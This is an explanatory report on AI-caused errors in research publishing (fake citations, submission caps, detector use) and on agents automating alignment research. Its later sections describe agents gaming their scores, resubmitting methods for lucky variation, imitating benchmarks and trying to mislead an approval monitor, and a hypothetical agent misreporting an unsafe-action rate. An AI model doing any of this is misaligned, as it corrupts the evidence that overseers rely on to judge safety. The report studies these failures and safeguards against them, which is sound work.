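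Journals' main penalty is retraction, which depends on somebody noticing the error. In October 2025, the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published a paper on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong, by a team that included a doctoral student and a senior professor at the University of Hong Kong. The paper had passed peer review, but within weeks a social media user pointed out that some of its references didn't exist, and Hong Kong news outlets reported the story. The professor said that the student had used AI to organise the references and hadn't checked the result. The journal retracted the paper in December.

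That was fast, probably because the case became a public scandal. The PNAS commentary, whose invented references the editors noticed themselves, stayed in the literature for about ten months. Most affected papers don't get that kind of public attention, and journals had corrected or retracted hardly any of the affected papers in the Lancet audit.

The paper that the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted in May 2026 had a deeper fault than the one in the Hong Kong case. Its author, a high-school student, had relied on AI to interpret the sources as well as to find them. Searching for the titles would expose only references to works that don't exist, and an editor would have to read the real sources to find out whether the paper described them correctly. In the Hong Kong case, the professor maintained that the research itself was sound, and readers could check the references without knowing any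 demography.

Both journals imposed the same penalty. Since an outside analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025, machine-learning researchers have argued about whether an invented reference should always mean losing the whole paper. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, lists the options: retract the papers, let authors correct them, or reject such papers before review in future. A correction fixes the reference list but leaves any other errors in place, and an invented reference may be a sign that nobody checked the text.

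### Limits on the number of papers

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October 2026 it has let each person submit only two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice with AI looks like. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

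Dietterich defends the limit as a matter of fairness. In a statement that Gault (2026) quotes, he said a fairly small group of authors submit many low-quality papers and take much of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Over the previous two years, they had grown by a little under 3% a month on average, so there is no sign of a slowdown.

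Two other venues also received far more papers after limiting how many each author could submit:

| Venue | New limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two papers a month per submitter | 40,363 (September 2026) | 42,152 (October 2026) |
| ICLR | 20 papers per author, one for new authors | About 20,000 (2026) | About 60,000 (2027) |
| STOC | Five papers per author | About 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) |

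Submissions might have grown even faster without the limits. STOC's organisers had expected 1,200–1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had recently grown by 50% and 66%, compared with 108% for STOC. But SODA and ITCS took submissions earlier in 2026, and AI tools for mathematics improved quickly during the year.

The limits also leave a lot of room for submissions to grow. Few people write more than 20 papers for one conference. ICLR has a stricter limit for people who have never published at a major conference in the field, but it doesn't restrict how many of them submit. arXiv's limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in a large team can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted.

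Even a submission limit that worked perfectly wouldn't change the chance that a given number or reference is wrong. It could reduce errors indirectly by giving moderators and reviewers more time for each paper, which might help them catch a larger share. The time moderators spend on each paper, how long authors wait, and the share of submissions from the most prolific people would be better measures of this than the total number of submissions.

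The limit also restricts researchers who produce good work quickly. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much volunteers can read, even though AI tools and laboratory automation can take a researcher from question to result in days. She adds that rejected submissions count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake uses up one of an author's two submissions for the month. Her argument is strongest for small teams, which have fewer co-authors to take turns submitting. The limit also conflicted with STOC's original call for papers, which allowed five papers per author but required every one to be on arXiv by the deadline. A single submitter could have posted only two of them in a month. Under the later rules, the organisers post the papers themselves.

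### False accusations and honest mistakes

An author can miss an invented reference without meaning to deceive anyone. If a careful researcher has a 1% chance of missing one in each paper, the chance of missing at least one over 20 papers is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Under a one-strike rule, that researcher could face the same ban as someone who posted a completely unchecked paper. Co-authors also risk a ban, because arXiv holds each author responsible for the entire text, including parts someone else wrote.

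Venues differ in how severely they penalize fake citations. ACL said that generating them with a model was as unacceptable as making them up by hand, but it later decided to let the authors resubmit through the normal process. They lost a publication slot and some months, but could still publish the work. That seems more proportionate to a single bad reference than a year's ban, although it may deter careless authors less.

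The risk of a false accusation is much greater when a venue penalises the way a text reads. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for light editing. Its chairs ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on all 969 submissions. They rejected 178 papers, ordinarily with no appeal, and asked for proof that another 123 had complied with the rule.

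The result depended heavily on how the chairs used the detector, which checks a paper passage by passage and reports the share it labels AI-generated. With passages of 250–350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored at least 90%, compared with only 12.7% with passages of about 100 words. The chairs cautiously chose the shorter passages, which lowered the scores even of papers that ChatGPT had written. They also set a lower threshold for authors who had denied using AI or had said nothing about it, and excluded 22 papers as a result.

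As a control, the chairs ran the detector on 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 2%, or about 18 papers in 969, though the stricter settings would reduce it. The chairs also had a model edit, translate or rewrite passages from ten of the old papers. They report that the detector flagged none of the uses that their policy might permit, including translation, which they classed as borderline. But ten passages are too few to rule out false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged a tenth of translated passages would still flag none of ten about a third of the time.

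Authors who could appeal had to supply a version of the paper from before the AI edits and show that the edits added no new substance. This might be easy for someone who had a model translate their own complete draft from another language, but authors above the highest threshold normally had no right to appeal. The rule also wasn't aimed at errors themselves. A paper translated by a model can be entirely accurate, and people can fill a paper with miscitations without using AI.

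Other venues do more to accommodate second-language authors. STOC doesn't require them to disclose help with grammar or clarity. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor video talk, which could be hard on someone who writes English well but speaks it less confidently. The organisers say that production quality won't count, and authors can ask for an exception. The organisers could also help by accepting a talk in another language with subtitles, which would still show whether the author understands the proof.

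## What this means for AI safety research done with automated help

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. It includes alignment research, which aims to make systems behave as their developers intend. Companies use results from this research when they decide whether to release a model, so a wrong number can influence a decision before anyone corrects it. In 2026 Anthropic researchers published two detailed accounts of AI agents that ran alignment experiments largely by themselves. In both projects, the agents found methods that scored well, but also ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

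### Agents that run alignment experiments

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

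PGR = (P − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers, and P is the strong model's score when it is trained with the new method. If W is 60%, S is 80% and P is 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

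That result doesn't mean that the agents nearly solved the general problem. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the gain may come from methods that happened to suit the test data. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, one failed on code. One of the best methods gained 0.5 points on Anthropic's own training system, which is within the noise, though the researchers suspect that their set-up was at fault.

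The second project covered more of the research process. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). The work on each problem followed these steps:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research.
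2. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a way to train a small open-weight model.
3. Each agent described its method in a "mini-paper" with at least five references and no results. The system froze the text before training, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the outcome.
4. One Claude monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected any important difference.
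5. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it.
6. The agents shared their results and started again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 90%, 30% and 0% of three gaps would score zero, while one that closed 40% of each would score 40%. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

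For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

People chose the problems and set the rules, but models did most of the checking. Chen and colleagues explain that the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. Claude therefore approved the code and looked for cheating afterwards, as well as proposing the methods and writing them up.

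### What went wrong

Monitors scanned the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them among their results.

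The true share could be higher, because 39 is only the number the monitors caught. The final reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents in the April project found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, although the task was to learn from the weak model's judgments. They also found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues tried to block such tricks, but the agents found new ones.

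Even without cheating, choosing the best of many attempts inflates a result. In the August project, the best method for each problem came from about 150 that were scored. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring one would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also tested the selected methods with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations. They hadn't used Petri's results to choose between methods.

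The comparison with people calls for similar caution. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas as the agents did. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Their abstract says the human researchers had only one attempt but doesn't mention the 150 methods, so someone citing the abstract alone could easily overstate the result.

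A smaller experiment more closely resembled a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 used Petri, the test that produced these scores, to improve its method, so the 65% is the best of many scores on the test it was optimising for. An independent test might well show a larger gap.

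### What makes safety research more or less exposed

The large audits of references and mistakes covered whole archives and conferences, so their error rates apply to safety papers only if safety papers resemble the others. Reviews of companies' safety claims offer some more specific evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's argument in a February 2026 risk report about the danger of its models automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and later updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. Because the review judges only one argument, it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

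Much safety research appears in preprints, blog posts and company reports, without journal review. For example, Thomas Kwa of METR published a mathematical analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, with a note that Claude had checked the maths but no second person had. The lack of journal review may matter less than it seems, since peer reviewers miss most fabricated references and rarely see the data behind a number. Kwa's note is more informative than most disclosure statements because readers can see exactly which check was missing.

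A more serious weakness is that many safety results are rates of rare behaviour, as scored by another model. If r is the true rate, s is the share of unsafe actions that the judge catches and f is the share of safe actions that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

r·s + (1 − r)·f

Suppose an automated judge catches 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If 3% of a model's actions were unsafe, the measured rate would be about 3.7%. If 0.3% were unsafe, it would be about 1.3%. A tenfold difference would look less than threefold, and most of the lower figure would be false alarms. A judge with few false alarms but many misses would instead make every model look safer than it is.

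Using similar models as writer, judge and reviewer can also make evidence less independent than it seems. If five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency, the chance that all five miss it is 0.001% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they share a judge whose errors make them all miss it together.

In other ways, safety research is easier to check than most science. Many experiments run entirely on computers, and both Anthropic projects released code. Another team could repeat one of the August training runs in about half an hour on a single graphics processor, whereas repeating a clinical trial takes years. But outsiders can't repeat tests on a company's unreleased models.

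### How 3% becomes 0.3%

Suppose a company releases a model only if it takes unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of trials. In a simulated office, a new model takes an unsafe action in 3 of 100 trials. An earlier test, with different safeguards, had 1,000 trials. An agent writing the summary combines the 3 unsafe actions from the new test with the 1,000 trials from the old one. It therefore reports a rate of 0.3% instead of 3%, and the model wrongly appears to meet the company's limit.

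| | Correct result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 3 | 3 |
| Trials | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rate | 3% | 0.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.6–8.5% | 0.06–0.9% |
| Expected unsafe actions in a million similar uses | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Below the 1% limit | No | Yes |

The mistake makes the result look both ten times better and more certain. The whole confidence interval for the reported rate is below 1%, so a manager who asked about the margin of error would be reassured. The risk report then repeats 0.3%, and the people deciding on the release may never see the original counts.

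Searching the result files would not catch this misattributed number, because both 3 and 1,000 appear in them. Recomputing the rate would expose the error if the calculation used only the new test's file, but not if it took the number of trials from the old one. A reader could also catch the error with the logic of the GRIM test, but only if the report still mentions the 100 trials. A rate from 100 trials has to be a whole-number percentage, so 0.3% is impossible.

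Running the test again would probably settle the matter. Another 100 trials would have an 81% chance of producing at least two unsafe actions if the true rate is 3%, but a chance of under 4% if the true rate is 0.3%. Rarer behaviours require more trials, and a company in a hurry to release a model may not run them.

The simplest protection is to print "3 of 100 trials" with the name of the run wherever the rate appears, including in the release decision. This wouldn't stop the agent from writing "3 of 1,000", but anyone could then check both figures against a single file.

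### The argument over automating alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) that automating alignment research is important and has a real chance of success. He wants AI systems that can do this research as well as the best human experts, because people alone may be too slow if AI advances quickly. He also thinks the attempt could fail if people can't evaluate the work, the AI sabotages it, or there isn't enough time or computing power. He suggests starting with experiments, which are easier to evaluate than conceptual arguments, and using the results to make progress on the harder questions.

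Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worry more about honest errors, which come from slips or false assumptions, than about deliberate misreporting, which means making a statement despite having evidence that it is false. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which agents do more and more of the experiments and help build the case that each new generation of AI is safe. They argue that this could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

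Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system is aligned. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the results say about the system's behaviour in general. They often have no clear way to tell whether that judgement is right, so people make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because agents may make "alien mistakes", which are unlike human ones and which human reviewers haven't learned to look for.

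Supporters of automation reply that people can check an experiment they didn't think of themselves. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with them. Other researchers can rerun the code, and AI can help find mistakes, as it did when Bianchi and colleagues ran an AI checker on 2,500 machine-learning papers. The savings from automation could also fund more checking. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers they hired.

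The April project supports both sides. The researchers found that the agents were exploiting patterns in the maths and coding data, but those shortcuts also worked on the harder questions the team had set aside as a test. Someone who only reran the code would have confirmed the score and might have concluded that the agents had learned to supervise a stronger model. The researchers had to look at how the methods worked to discover that this interpretation of the score was wrong.

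Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and limit their conclusions to problems that a benchmark or auditing tool can measure, so the two sides partly agree. They disagree more about how much success on those problems should increase confidence about the others. Repeating an experiment can correct a wrong denominator, but it can't show that a model behaving well in a test will do so when it has more power or knows that nobody is watching. Wen and colleagues themselves expect agents to eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

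### Releasing logs and checking the judge

Researchers usually publish only the attempts that worked, but agents record their failures by default, as Wen and colleagues point out. With the full logs, a reader could see that a method was the best of 150 or that an agent had submitted the same model repeatedly. In the office example, the logs would show how many trials took place.

Logs are only useful if someone reads them, and they can be very long, so a person could start with a random sample of the trials that the AI judge marked safe. If the reader checks n trials and finds no unsafe actions, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate among trials marked safe is about 3/n. Checking 300 trials would support a limit of 1%, and checking 1,000 would support a limit of 0.3%. That is a lot of reading for one number, but it is feasible when a release could depend on the result.

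With a second judge from a different developer, people could read mainly the trials where the two judges disagree, plus a smaller random sample of the others in case both judges make the same mistake. Freezing a description of the method before the results arrive, as in the August project, takes little effort and would help human researchers too. It stops an agent from inventing a reason for a lucky result, but it doesn't prevent wrong numbers, because the frozen text contains no results.

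Companies can't release every log. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Its alternative is to let outside evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own staff. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes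 many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Access | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Whether public safety claims match internal evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Whether existing tests and monitors missed bad behaviour in that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice |
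| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, models' raw reasoning and safety documents | How well the tests measure behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Problems in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Evaluators with transcripts could catch a wrong denominator by counting the trials themselves, but those who see only a company's report could catch it only if the report contradicts itself. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report without other internal evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but didn't remove anything.

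A separate METR team had much more information. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Its work shows how access can expose a misleading claim even when the number behind it is correct. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of Anthropic's report gave an estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but says the models might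 already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check METR's work in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR could say what kind of evidence was missing, which readers of an ordinary company report wouldn't learn, but nobody outside can recalculate the result.

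OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report. Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. Its members can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangement much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam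 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Access also doesn't guarantee independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close socially to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. This objection is strongest where a finding depends on judgement. Readers can check a published count against the relevant logs without trusting METR's motives, but they have to trust those motives when the evidence is secret. There are also no agreed standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

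Evaluators may have nothing definite to verify in the broadest claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that could be clearly proved or disproved. Evaluators also can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. They can confirm that a model took 3 unsafe actions in 100 trials without knowing how it will behave in untested situations.

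Small teams have to choose carefully even among the numbers they can check. If a risk report contains 200 numbers and two are wrong, checking 20 at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of the errors. Evaluators would do better to start with the few figures that a release decision depends on and trace each one back to the original trials.
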